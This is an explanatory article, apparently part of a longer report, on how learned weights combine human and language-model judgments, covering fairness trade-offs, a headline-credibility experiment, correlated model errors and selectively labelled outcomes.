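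Dressel and Farid also showed the descriptions to new participants with the defendant's race included. Accuracy was 66.5 per cent, and the errors were still skewed in the same direction, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* Tan and colleagues found that knowing the defendant's race raised the crowd's scores for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones, but only by about 0.15 on a ten-point scale.

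Equal error rates can conflict with another standard of fairness. *Bias in the Machine?* describes how the news organisation ProPublica criticised COMPAS because its false positive and false negative rates differed by race. The developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) showed that an imperfect predictor can't meet both standards if rearrest rates differ between groups.

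A small calculation shows why. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group and 30 of 100 in another will reoffend. In both groups, a predictor catches 60 per cent of them, and 60 per cent of its "high risk" labels are correct. In the first group, it correctly labels 30 people, so it must wrongly label 20 of the 50 who won't reoffend, or 40 per cent. In the second, it correctly labels 18 and wrongly labels 12 of 70, or 17 per cent. (Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of reoffending.)

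Equal error rates can also come from useless predictions. Lin and colleagues examined data in which 11 per cent of defendants were rearrested for a violent crime. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested for one is 89 per cent accurate, the same as COMPAS, and gives every group a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 100 per cent.

### When fair judges make an unfair combination

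Even if every judge has the same error rate for both groups, their majority vote may have different error rates. Suppose three people each judge 80 per cent of headlines correctly, whether the headlines are about men or women. They make their mistakes about men independently but all make the same mistakes about women. Their majority vote is correct for 89.6 per cent of headlines about men and 80 per cent of headlines about women.

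Blum and colleagues studied programs that, like EXP4, follow one expert at a time, but with full feedback. Such a program's error rate is an average of the experts' error rates, so the order of the cases matters but shared mistakes don't. If cases arrive at random, the program can find and follow the best expert, and its errors will be as equal across groups as that expert's. Blum and colleagues asked whether a program can match the best expert and keep its errors equal when cases may arrive in any order.

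For false positives and false negatives, they proved that in general it can't. Their first proof concerns programs that ignore which group a case is about. In a version with headlines, Kit labels everything altered, and Lou is wrong slightly more than 25 per cent of the time whatever the headline. Headlines about men and women are equally common. Half of the headlines about men are real in both halves of the period. None of the headlines about women are real in the first half, and all of them are in the second.

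In the first half, Kit makes slightly fewer mistakes than Lou, so the program has to follow Kit almost all the time to match Kit's accuracy. It therefore misses nearly every real headline about men. In the second half, Kit is wrong 75 per cent of the time and the program switches to Lou. All the real headlines about women appear after the switch.

| Weights | Headlines about | False negatives | False positives | All errors |
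|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set | men | 62.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| One set | women | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Separate sets | men | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Separate sets | women | 50% | 0% | 25% |

The last two rows show what would happen if the program used exponential weights separately for each group. It would follow Lou on men from the start. On women, it would stay with Kit for the first third of the second half, because Kit had built up a good record. The overall error rates are equal, but there is still a false negative gap, in the opposite direction.

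A second proof covers programs that can take the group into account in any way. One expert labels everything altered and another labels everything real. At first, nearly all headlines are altered, and a headline about the smaller group is real only when the program is about 99 per cent likely to call it altered. A program that stays below that level falls too far behind the first expert, and one that reaches it misses almost all of the smaller group's real headlines. Later, every headline about the larger group is real, so the program has to start accepting them to keep up with the second expert. If the smaller group accounts for a quarter of the headlines, the two groups' false negative rates differ by at least about 32 points.

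Outcomes in ordinary life rarely depend on a program's weights in this way. The proof shows that equal errors can't be guaranteed, but it doesn't imply that gaps will be that large in practice, and it doesn't cover groups of equal size.

Blum and colleagues proved that using separate exponential weights for each group keeps a program's overall error rates nearly equal across groups in the long run, if each expert has the same error rate for both groups. This works because exponential weights eventually do about as well as the best expert, and no better, so the program's error rate for each group stays close to that expert's. If the experts' own rates differ slightly between groups, that difference is added to the possible gap. But with five experts, the guarantee requires about 23,000 headlines about each group to limit the gap to five percentage points.

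This result requires separate weights for each group. Suppose the program instead uses one set of weights, and two experts take turns being right about every headline. The first expert is right during a run of headlines about men, and the second during the next run, which is about women. The second is then right during another run about men, and the first during a final run about women. Each expert is wrong half the time about each group. But each time the program has learned from headlines about men which expert to trust, the headlines switch to women and that expert is wrong. The program's errors therefore fall almost entirely on women.

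To keep the gap between groups small, an algorithm must also do no better than the best expert. Some algorithms can beat every expert by following one for a while and then switching to another. Blum and colleagues show that these algorithms can produce a gap of nearly 50 points even with separate weights for each group, because one group's cases may arrive in an order that makes switching easy and the other's in an order that makes it impossible.

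The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to Meta-CMAB, which can beat the best expert. It also doesn't cover the expertise tree in the headline experiment. The tree could learn separate weights for headlines about gender, but it used the same weights for headlines about men and headlines about women.

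## Did learned weights reduce bias in the headline experiment?

Learned weights made errors smaller and more even across different kinds of headline, and the expertise tree did best on both measures. The evidence that learned weights reduced group bias is weaker. The main statistical test compares headlines about age, ethnicity and gender with one another, so it can't show whether the combined judgments treated men and women, or Black and white people, more equally.

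### How the experiment worked

Earlier tests of these algorithms had used simulated experts or human judgments from other tasks. In *Bias Mitigation in Decision-Making with Expert Advice*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) proposed an online quiz to collect more suitable data. They planned to ask whether headlines were false, whether candidates should get loans and whether people were likely to reoffend. The results Abels and colleagues released in 2024 cover only the headlines.

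The researchers looked for headlines that contrasted two social groups and were clearly good or bad news for one of them. "Across Age Groups, Whites Fared Worse in Employment Rates" is bad news for white people and, by implication, good news for African-Americans. They left out headlines that weren't clearly good or bad news for anyone, such as one about a rapper's popularity with white people. They swapped the groups in each of the 120 real headlines to make 120 altered ones.

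They divided these into five sets of 48. Each set had eight real and eight altered headlines on each of the three topics, and the two versions of a headline went into different sets. Forty people rated each set, without knowing how many of the headlines were real. The raters came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and half of them finished within nine minutes, or about 11 seconds per headline.

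The participants worked alone, and the researchers simulated groups afterwards. For each set and each even group size from 2 to 36, they drew 1,000 random groups from the 40 people who had rated that set. For each headline, a program then combined the group's ratings, made a decision and learned from the outcome. No headline appeared twice in a run, so the program never made a decision about a headline it had already learned from.

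Abels and colleagues describe the feedback in two ways. In their pseudocode, the program selects a headline and learns only whether that one is real, but in the main text, it learns which headlines are real after each decision. The results count correctly identified headlines, which fits the second description better. If so, the program had full feedback, and the experiment mainly tests how well each method learns from a short record.

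The study appears to have no later journal or conference version. Abels's profile at VUB (a university in Brussels) and ML Anthology's *Abels, Axel* entry list newer papers but not this one. Abels and Lenaerts still cited the preprint in August 2025.

### What people got wrong

People could barely tell real headlines from altered ones, and they were too ready to believe headlines about age. The average ratings below follow from the errors that Abels and colleagues report, because the error on an altered headline is its rating and the error on a real one is one minus its rating.

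| Topic | Average rating, real | Average rating, altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.625 | 0.579 | 0.046 |
| Ethnicity | 0.541 | 0.444 | 0.097 |
| Gender | 0.563 | 0.486 | 0.077 |

Perfect ratings would be 1 for every real headline and 0 for every altered one. For age, even the altered headlines had an average rating above one half. People were more sceptical of the ethnicity headlines, none of which fell into the "believed either way" quadrant.

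The stories on each topic might have caused this pattern, since some are more plausible than others. To check, the researchers moved stories between topics, for instance by replacing "men" and "women" with age groups. People rarely doubted both versions of the new age headlines (2 of 80 based on gender stories and 3 of 80 based on ethnicity stories). They never believed both versions of an ethnicity headline, whichever topic its story came from. So the topic itself seems to affect how sceptical people are.

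This scepticism is different from favouring one group over another. For age, people made more mistakes on altered headlines than on real ones, whether the news was good or bad. This suggests that people were generally credulous about age headlines rather than biased towards the young or the old.

The errors on ethnicity look more like prejudice. People were especially likely to be wrong about altered headlines with good news for white people and real headlines with bad news for white people. One would expect both mistakes from someone who assumes that white people do better.

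For gender, errors were similar for all kinds of headline except altered ones with bad news about men. Abels and Lenaerts note that people were less sceptical of bad news about men. Whether a headline was real or altered, and whether it was good or bad news, explained about 10 per cent of the variation in error rankings for gender, compared with about 41 per cent each for age and ethnicity.

Participants' gender and age made a small difference on headlines about those topics, but their ethnicity made no significant difference on any topic. The ethnicity comparison put all 78 participants who were not white into one group, so it could have missed differences among them.

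### Which methods were most accurate?

The study's main baseline is a confidence-weighted vote. It gives "very likely" more weight than "likely", as an average of the coded ratings would but a plain majority vote would not.

The confidence-weighted vote was right 64.0 per cent of the time and the plain majority 54.8 per cent, a statistically significant difference. Confidence was therefore worth using, but only as a weak guide to accuracy. People's most confident answers were right 60.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.2 per cent for less confident ones. Someone who calls a headline "very likely" to be real should be right much more often than that. The confidence-weighted vote also gives a reliable person and an unreliable one the same influence if they report equal confidence. It consistently did worse than the best member of the group.

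EXP4 also consistently did worse than the best member. By the last headline, the gap was not significantly different from the confidence-weighted vote's. EXP4 is designed to find the best member, and 48 headlines are too few to do that reliably.

Meta-CMAB and the expertise tree were more accurate and learned quickly, although they started out no better than the confidence-weighted vote. The figures below show how often each beat the top members of groups of 36.

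| Method | Beat the best member | Beat the second-best member |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-CMAB | 30% of runs | 40% of runs |
| Expertise tree | 45% of runs | 56% of runs |

In these groups, the tree began to do better than the best member after 24 headlines, and Meta-CMAB did so after 42, near the end of a run. The tree was ahead for longer, but usually not by enough to make up for its slow start. In groups of eight or more, the tree was doing better than the best member by the end.

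Luck makes the best member in hindsight especially hard to beat over such a short record. Suppose 36 people each have a 55 per cent chance of judging any headline correctly and make mistakes independently. After 48 headlines, the best of them would typically have judged about 70 per cent correctly, by luck. That person would probably do much worse on the next 48, so losing narrowly to the best member is still a good result.

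The number of simulations makes the results look more certain than they are. Each of the five sets had only 40 raters, so any two groups of 36 from the same set share at least 32 people. The 5,000 runs at that size are closer to repeated tests of five crowds, with a few people swapped each time, than to tests of 5,000 separate crowds. The confidence intervals come from resampling the runs, so they show how precise the simulation is, not how much the results would vary with 200 new people.

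As groups grew, the tree divided the headlines more often, and in the largest groups it usually learned separate weights for all three topics. Abels and colleagues suggest that larger groups are more likely to include topic specialists. But larger groups also give the program more chances to find a misleading pattern, so the tree's accuracy on new headlines is better evidence that separate weights helped than how often it divided the headlines.

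Some of the improvement may come from learned weights reducing the influence of careless raters, which makes any group more accurate, regardless of prejudice or special knowledge. The fastest answers were the least accurate, probably because some people clicked through without reading.

### Did errors become more even?

The researchers tested for bias with the kind of regression described earlier, using separate coefficients for the topic, for whether a headline was real, and for combinations of the two. Adding the coefficients that apply to each kind of headline gives its expected error. For example, the simple average's expected error for real headlines about ethnicity is 0.579 − 0.135 − 0.204 + 0.219 = 0.459.

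| Headline | Simple average | EXP4 | Meta-CMAB | Expertise tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, altered | 0.579 | 0.537 | 0.431 | 0.319 |
| Age, real | 0.375 | 0.411 | 0.352 | 0.322 |
| Ethnicity, altered | 0.444 | 0.449 | 0.344 | 0.266 |
| Ethnicity, real | 0.459 | 0.357 | 0.399 | 0.254 |
| Gender, altered | 0.486 | 0.501 | 0.375 | 0.276 |
| Gender, real | 0.437 | 0.291 | 0.406 | 0.308 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.204 | 0.246 | 0.087 | 0.068 |

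Meta-CMAB and the tree had lower errors than the simple average on all six kinds of headline, and their errors varied much less from one kind to another. The simple average's highest error was 54 per cent above its lowest, compared with about a quarter for both Meta-CMAB and the tree. Most of this reduction in variation came with Meta-CMAB's global weights. The tree's main advantage over Meta-CMAB was that it made smaller errors on every kind of headline.

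These errors measure how far predictions are from the truth, not how often labels are wrong. A method that rated every real headline 0.6 and every altered one 0.4 would have an error of 0.4, even though it labeled every headline correctly. Averages of many people's ratings tend to stay near one half, so a learned combination can reduce its error partly by moving predictions further from one half.

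However, bolder predictions can't explain why the errors became more even. Moving every average rating twice as far from one half would change the errors on age headlines from 0.579 and 0.375 to 0.658 and 0.250, doubling the gap. The learned weights must have narrowed the gap by changing whose ratings counted or how they counted.

One clear change is that the tree did not overestimate how many headlines about age were real. The simple average gave these headlines a mean rating of 0.60, although only half were real. The mean was 0.54 for Meta-CMAB and 0.50 for the tree.

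Negative weights can correct such a lean. Suppose most people's ratings of age headlines average 0.60, and one person rates every age headline 0.75. Giving the others a total weight of 1.2 and that person −0.2 lowers the average combined rating to 0.57. The headlines stay in the same order, so this reduces the lean toward belief without making the combined ratings any worse at telling the headlines apart.

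### Why a non-significant gap isn't enough

None of the tree's coefficients for topic or authenticity was statistically significant. Abels and colleagues take this as a sign that the tree effectively mitigated individual biases. But none of EXP4's coefficients was significant either, and its expected errors varied more than those of any other method, from 0.291 to 0.537.

EXP4 passes the test because its results are so noisy. Its standard error for the gap between real and altered age headlines was nearly three times the simple average's and more than four times the tree's. EXP4's wide spread doesn't prove it was more biased either, because imprecise estimates differ from one another by chance. The researchers do not present EXP4 as a success, and point out that its errors were generally large.

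The tree's results are more precise but still compatible with a gap of 0.1. Its expected error on altered headlines was 0.053 lower for ethnicity than for age, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.118 lower to 0.012 higher.

A better test is whether the gaps changed. The standard errors given below for these changes are approximate because they were calculated as if the two methods' results were independent, although both methods used the same people and headlines.

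| Gap in expected error | Simple average | Expertise tree | Change | Standard error of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real minus altered, age | −0.204 | +0.003 | 0.207 | 0.047 |
| Ethnicity minus age, altered | −0.135 | −0.053 | 0.082 | 0.048 |
| Gender minus age, altered | −0.093 | −0.043 | 0.050 | 0.060 |

The first change is more than four times its standard error, which is strong evidence that the tree reduced people's excessive belief in age headlines. The other two changes are in the right direction but could be due to chance. Meta-CMAB also reduced the first gap, by 0.125 (standard error about 0.053). The tree reduced it by a further 0.082 (standard error 0.042). That further reduction is just under twice its standard error, so it is only suggestive evidence that local weights made errors more even than global weights did.

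(The preprint's explanation of these results contains a slip. It gives Meta-CMAB's coefficient for gender as −0.036, which is EXP4's. Meta-CMAB's is −0.056. Neither is significant, so the conclusion is the same.)

A larger problem is that these regressions do not account for which group the news favours, so they could miss people's most troubling errors on ethnicity, which concerned good and bad news about white people. The tree used the same weights whichever group the news favoured, so it could reduce that bias only by giving more weight to less biased people or by making opposite biases offset each other.

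There is some evidence that they did. When Abels and Lenaerts reanalysed the ratings, the tree's counterfactual bias in favour of white people was about half that of the simple average, at 0.05 compared with 0.11 on altered headlines and 0.08 compared with 0.17 on real ones.

Abels and colleagues registered their questions before the experiment, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. But the registered questions they list are about which algorithm is most accurate and whether individual people are biased, not whether an algorithm's combined judgments are less biased than the simple average. That part of the analysis therefore deserves more caution.

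### Did framing effects shrink?

The simple average and EXP4 sorted the 120 pairs of headlines into the four framing quadrants as follows.

| Method | False stereotype | Believed either way | Correctly judged | Doubted either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 19 | 34 | 52 | 15 |
| EXP4 | 16 | 41 | 49 | 14 |

A correctly judged pair has two correct labels, a pair with both versions judged true or both judged false has one, and a false stereotype has none. The simple average therefore gets 2 × 52 + 34 + 15, or 153, of the 240 labels right. EXP4 gets 2 × 49 + 41 + 14, also 153. The two methods made the same number of mistakes, but EXP4 produced fewer false stereotypes and more often judged both versions of a headline true.

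The more successful methods reduced false stereotypes from 19 pairs to 8. Meta-CMAB also classified both versions of a headline as true less often. But the number of pairs it classified as false in both versions rose by two-thirds, from 15 to 25, although Abels and colleagues describe the prevalence of these negative framing effects as "similar".

That increase could matter to a platform. If a pair moves from "believed either way" to "doubted either way", the program makes the same number of mistakes, but it now rejects the real headline instead of accepting the altered one. The platform could then suppress genuine news instead of spreading false news. Whether that is better depends on what the platform does with doubted headlines. Sending them to a fact-checker is much less harmful than removing them.

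The tree had fewer pairs in the biased quadrants, so it appears to have reduced framing effects without this shift towards doubt.

### How far do the results apply?

All this evidence comes from one dataset. The participants were online workers from English-speaking countries, and the researchers chose headlines to bring out stereotypes. Other populations may have different biases, and a more varied set of headlines may produce less bias or a different kind. The planned questions about loans and reoffending would have shown whether the methods also work when people judge individuals instead of claims about groups.

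The tree's task was also unusually easy, because it had only three known topics to split on and no irrelevant features. Real headlines don't always fit a single topic. A headline about older women's pensions concerns both age and gender, so someone would have to decide which weights to use.

Feedback was just as convenient. The program learned the correct answer after every decision, with no delays or mistakes by fact-checkers.

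The participants never discussed the headlines, which made it easier to see what each method did with their ratings. But people who talk first may share useful knowledge or persuade one another to make the same mistake, so weights learned from independent ratings might not suit a panel that deliberates.

The researchers also assumed that swapping the groups in a headline always made it false. That is often reasonable, but a survey that finds men more optimistic about money one year might find women more optimistic the next. A participant could then give a well-informed answer to an altered headline and still be marked wrong. The learned weights would give more influence to people who agreed with the answer key, including on any headlines where the key was wrong.

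Finally, a platform's headlines may not be evenly split between real and altered, as they were in the experiment. Suppose 90 per cent of the age headlines it receives are real. The simple average's tendency to rate age headlines as real would then make it more accurate. With the expected errors above, its average error on these headlines would be 0.9 × 0.375 + 0.1 × 0.579, or 0.395, compared with 0.477 when half are real. The tree's error would stay at about 0.32, so the tree would still be more accurate, but its advantage would be about half as large.

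## What changes when language models join the crowd?

Language models judged the headlines more accurately than people did, but they tended to make the same mistakes. Averaging several models therefore helped only slightly. Learned weights helped more, especially in groups that also included people. Newer models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, but when one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

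Abels and Lenaerts gave the headlines to 18 language models from seven companies. The models chose from the same five answers as the human participants, but before each headline the researchers showed them four other headlines on the same topic with the correct answers. The average person was right 55.0 per cent of the time. Every model did better, with scores ranging from 55.4 per cent for a small Mistral model to 72.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

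### How alike are two experts' mistakes?

Abels and Lenaerts measured shared mistakes with the Q-statistic, which compares two experts' answers to the same questions:

*Q* = (*ad* − *bc*)/(*ad* + *bc*)

Here *a* is the number of questions both experts get right, *b* is the number only the first gets right, *c* is the number only the second gets right, and *d* is the number both get wrong. *Q* is zero if their mistakes are unrelated and positive if they tend to be wrong about the same questions. In the examples below, two experts each judge 60 of 100 headlines correctly.

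| Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | *Q* | Similar to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 48 | 16 | 0 | unrelated mistakes |
| 41 | 38 | 21 | 0.41 | two people |
| 43 | 34 | 23 | 0.55 | mixed groups |
| 49 | 22 | 29 | 0.84 | two models |

The averages in the study were 0.39 among people, 0.86 among models and 0.55 in mixed groups. In the example, when one person is wrong about a headline, the other is also wrong about half the time, compared with nearly three-quarters of the time for two models.

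*Q* is usually larger than an ordinary correlation, which would be 0.54 for the two models in the example. It can also exaggerate how interchangeable two experts are. Suppose both are right about 60 headlines, both are wrong about 20, and only the first is right about the remaining 20. *Q* is then 1, its maximum, even though the first expert is right about half of the headlines the second gets wrong.

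### Which groups did best?

Abels and Lenaerts tested groups of 2 to 16 members. Some groups contained randomly chosen models, and others the models that scored highest on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The table gives the accuracy of groups of eight.

| Group | Simple average | Global weights | Expertise tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.611 | 0.671 | 0.749 |
| Random models | 0.652 | 0.703 | 0.701 |
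| Highest-scoring models | 0.654 | 0.738 | 0.752 |
| People and random models | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.777 |
| People and highest-scoring models | 0.678 | 0.772 | 0.813 |

Models beat people when judgments were simply averaged, but not always when an expertise tree combined them. With the tree, eight people beat eight randomly chosen models and almost matched the eight highest-scoring ones, even though the average person was barely better than chance.

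Among the highest-scoring models, local weights gained 1.4 percentage points over global ones, compared with 7.8 points among people. Local weights helped people because different people were good at different topics, whereas the best models tended to be good at all of them. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two most accurate models overall, were both among the top four on age, ethnicity and gender. Global weights can already favour models like these, so separate weights for each topic added little, and each set had to be learned from fewer headlines.

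Adding members also helped groups of people more than groups of models. The simple average of randomly chosen models stopped improving at about four members, whereas groups of people kept improving. When the researchers added models from the highest MMLU score to the lowest, larger groups became less accurate, even with an expertise tree. Each new model was weaker than those already in the group and made similar mistakes.

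Abels and Lenaerts fitted all these weights by cross-validation on known answers, not from bandit feedback. But each person rated only 16 headlines per topic, so in any group that included people, the tree had to fit eight weights for a topic from fewer than 16 headlines. Gains this large are surprising with so little data, and a test on new headlines would show how far they persist.

### Did the models' bias towards White people shrink?

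The models' most consistent bias was to rate good news as more believable when it was about White people than when it was about African-Americans. All 18 models showed this counterfactual bias on genuine headlines, and its size ranged from 0.06 to 0.33 on the scale from 0 to 1. The table shows its size in groups of eight.

| Group | Simple average | Global weights | Expertise tree |
|---|---|---|---|
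| People | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Random models | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Highest-scoring models | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| People and random models | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| People and highest-scoring models | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Replacing some of the people with high-scoring language models and taking a simple average raised accuracy from 0.611 to 0.678, but it also raised bias from 0.17 to 0.23.

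Averaging can also make a bias more consistent. Only a minority of the models were significantly more inclined to believe altered headlines with good news about women than those with good news about men, but the simple average of the models showed a significant bias in that direction. Averaging cancelled some of the models' unrelated errors but kept the bias they shared.

Global weights reduced the random models' bias towards White people from 0.24 to 0.14, and the tree did no better. Because every model was biased in the same direction, positive weights that add up to one could not have reduced the bias below 0.06, the bias of the least biased model. The best tree that combined people and models reached 0.04, probably because some people had little of this bias or were biased in the opposite direction.

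Abels and Lenaerts describe the mixed groups as free of significant bias, but each average covers so few headlines that a moderate bias could easily go undetected. Counterfactual bias also shrinks if a method moves all its ratings closer to one half. Still, the drop from 0.23 to 0.04 is large, and accuracy rose at the same time.

### Do newer models share more of their mistakes?

Stronger models tend to make more correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among individually accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim reached a similar result with newer models. They asked models which of two answers was better and compared three strong models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) with five small models that anyone can download.

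The last two columns below are approximate because they are calculated from each group's average accuracy and average correlation. RewardBench and PKU-SafeRLHF are collections of paired answers.

| Task and models | Accuracy | Correlation of errors | Two models both wrong | If one is wrong, chance that another is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, strong | 92% | 0.56 | 5% | 60% |
| RewardBench, small | 66% | 0.20 | 16% | 47% |
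| PKU-SafeRLHF, strong | 71% | 0.60 | 21% | 72% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, small | 65% | 0.29 | 19% | 54% |

On RewardBench, the strong models shared a larger proportion of their mistakes than the small models did, but they made so few that two of them were wrong together much less often. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the strong models were only slightly more accurate than the small ones, and two of them were wrong together at least as often. More accurate models can therefore make fewer shared mistakes even as a second opinion becomes less useful for catching the mistakes that remain.

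Using strong models from different companies didn't make their errors more independent. The strong models' errors had an average correlation of 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The average correlation between a strong model and a small one was only 0.07.

These comparisons are between strong and weak models, not between older and newer models from the same companies. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares older and newer OpenAI and Google models used to measure the sentiment of texts. With the newer models, the correlation between the two companies' results rose only from 0.91 to 0.92. This correlation measures agreement rather than shared error, since two models can agree because both are right. The proportion of errors that models share has probably grown as models have improved, but there is little direct evidence of a trend.

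Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2 per cent of the problems, about two and a half times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs. This estimate rests on only 17 problems. A vote cannot be right on such problems, because it can only pick an answer that some model gave. A weighted sum of yes-or-no ratings can avoid this limit by using negative weights.

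### Do learned weights still help?

A majority vote among recent models is often less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models on legal questions was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, so they could outvote those that were right.

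Choosing a different model for each question is an extreme form of local weighting. Chen tried this on a mix of general questions, where the best model scored 92.3 per cent and a perfect choice of model for every question would have scored 96.7 per cent. Four programs designed to predict the right model captured at most 9 per cent of that gain. The questions contained little information about which model would succeed, just as a headline's topic contained little information about which random models would succeed.

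The clearest gains from learned weights come from forecasting. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate the probabilities of events. Douven fitted weights on 160 earlier questions and tested them on 94 that resolved after the models' training data ended. The squared error was 0.241 with learned weights and 0.313 with a simple average.

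Always answering 50 per cent, however, would have scored 0.25, which is better than the simple average and only slightly worse than the learned weights. Much of the improvement probably came from making the forecasts less confident. A formula that used only the difference between two models' forecasts scored 0.243, and it can only give probabilities between 27 and 73 per cent. The learned weights beat the simple average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so their advantage came from avoiding a few very large errors.

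The weights were consistent with the theory of shared errors. Models whose errors were less related to everyone else's tended to get weights further from zero, whether positive or negative, while individual accuracy had almost no effect on the size of the weights. Nine of the 15 weights were negative.

Learned weights also beat simple averaging in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, which studied pairs of weaker forecasting models. The weights didn't have to add up to one, so they could correct a consistent bias as well as give more weight to the more reliable model. This may matter, because *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that three older models overestimated the chance of events by 7 to 14 percentage points. But a control experiment in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* found that correcting each model separately could not generally explain the gains. Using more than two or three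 models brought little further improvement.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models. The best mix used two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy, but leaving it out reduced the mix's accuracy the most because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost interchangeable. The researchers chose and scored the mix on the same 113 questions, so they probably overestimated its advantage.

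Weights helped much less in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families decided, for example, whether one sentence contradicted another. By the headcount measure, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges on three sets of such questions. Weighting them by accuracy, or using a more elaborate standard method, closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. On the hardest set, the gap was 22 percentage points, so the improvement was at most about 2.4 points.

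Kohli concludes that better aggregation can't overcome correlated errors. That is true of errors that all the models share equally, but the methods Kohli tested weren't designed to use differences in how much the models' errors overlap, which Douven's regression could do. The judges were also similar in accuracy, so weighting them by accuracy could not help much.

### Do people still add anything?

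People can supply correct answers that models miss, even when most models are more accurate than they are. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five models from 2024 or earlier. Each physician or model could list up to five diagnoses. The models failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model, but an individual physician listed it in 30 to 38 per cent of the cases a model had missed.

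Groups that combined physicians and language models were more accurate than groups of either alone. Zöller and colleagues gave each model its own weight, based on its accuracy in a separate part of the data. All physicians shared one weight because many had diagnosed only a few cases. Sharing a weight is practical when participants change often, but it can't identify the best physicians. The main results don't show how much of the improvement came from the weights and how much from combining physicians with models.

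Giving people's predictions the same weight as a strong model's can reduce accuracy. In a tournament on predicting the success of new ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combining the best human's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was less accurate than using the model alone. The tournament used standard rules for combining rankings and scores, so it did not test whether learned weights would have done better.

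Small models can supply some of the variety that people do. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six strong ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent on RewardBench and from 67.3 to 71.3 per cent on PKU-SafeRLHF. But on RewardBench, a vote among only GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3 per cent of the time.

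Whether a person can safely use a model's advice also depends on what they know about its record. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider someone who can see how a model's predictions relate to their own but doesn't know exactly how accurate the model is. If the two tend to err in opposite directions, giving the model a small weight is guaranteed to help, provided its predictions contain at least a known minimum of information. If they tend to err in the same direction, the benefit is guaranteed only when the model is accurate enough, and the person inaccurate enough, to make up for the overlap in their errors. Someone who knows exactly how accurate the model is can benefit from any useful information it adds in either case.

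In the forecasting and social science data that Byun and Wilder examined, people and models tended to err in the same direction. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced this overlap but didn't reliably remove it.

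## What if outcomes are missing, late or biased?

Learned weights can be inaccurate when the outcomes used to learn them are missing, late or biased. A simple average doesn't use outcomes, so bad records can't distort its weights, but it keeps any mistake that most of the experts share. The better method depends on what is wrong with the outcomes.

### Outcomes known only for approved cases

A bank never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid a loan, and a court can't see whether a defendant it kept in jail would have missed a hearing. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It also arises in medicine, where doctors establish a definite diagnosis only for the patients they choose to test (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026).

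Suppose a lender consults three loan officers about 100 applicants from the north of a city and 100 from the south. In each group, 80 would repay. Mia recommends lending to everyone. Ned and Omar recommend lending to every northerner and no southerners. The lender follows the majority, so it lends only to northerners.

| Officer | Right about the loans made | Right about all applicants |
|---|---|---|
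| Mia | 80 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
| Ned | 80 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Omar | 80 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The officers gave the same advice on every loan the lender made, so their records are identical and give a program no basis for changing their weights. Separate weights for southerners wouldn't help, because the program has no outcomes for southerners to learn from. A simple average leads to the same decisions as the learned weights, so it is no safer here.

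If Ned and Omar had instead been too generous to southerners, the lender would have made the loans, seen the defaults and trusted the two of them less. *Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage, 2024) describes the same asymmetry among employers. An employer who overestimates a group hires more of its members and discovers the mistake, while one who underestimates it stops hiring them and never finds out. An experiment with an artificial labour market supported the paper's main predictions.

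Benson and Lepage (2025), in *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, found this pattern in the records of a large US retailer with more than 27,000 managers. Good and bad experiences were about as common with Black hires as with white ones. But managers whose early Black hires worked out badly, for instance by leaving quickly, hired fewer Black workers for a long time afterwards. Benson and Lepage estimate that managers' first experiences alone reduced later Black hiring by 7.3 per cent, or about 1,000 people a year. Managers didn't seem to respond to what happened to colleagues in the same store, so pooling many managers' records would give each of them evidence they currently ignore.

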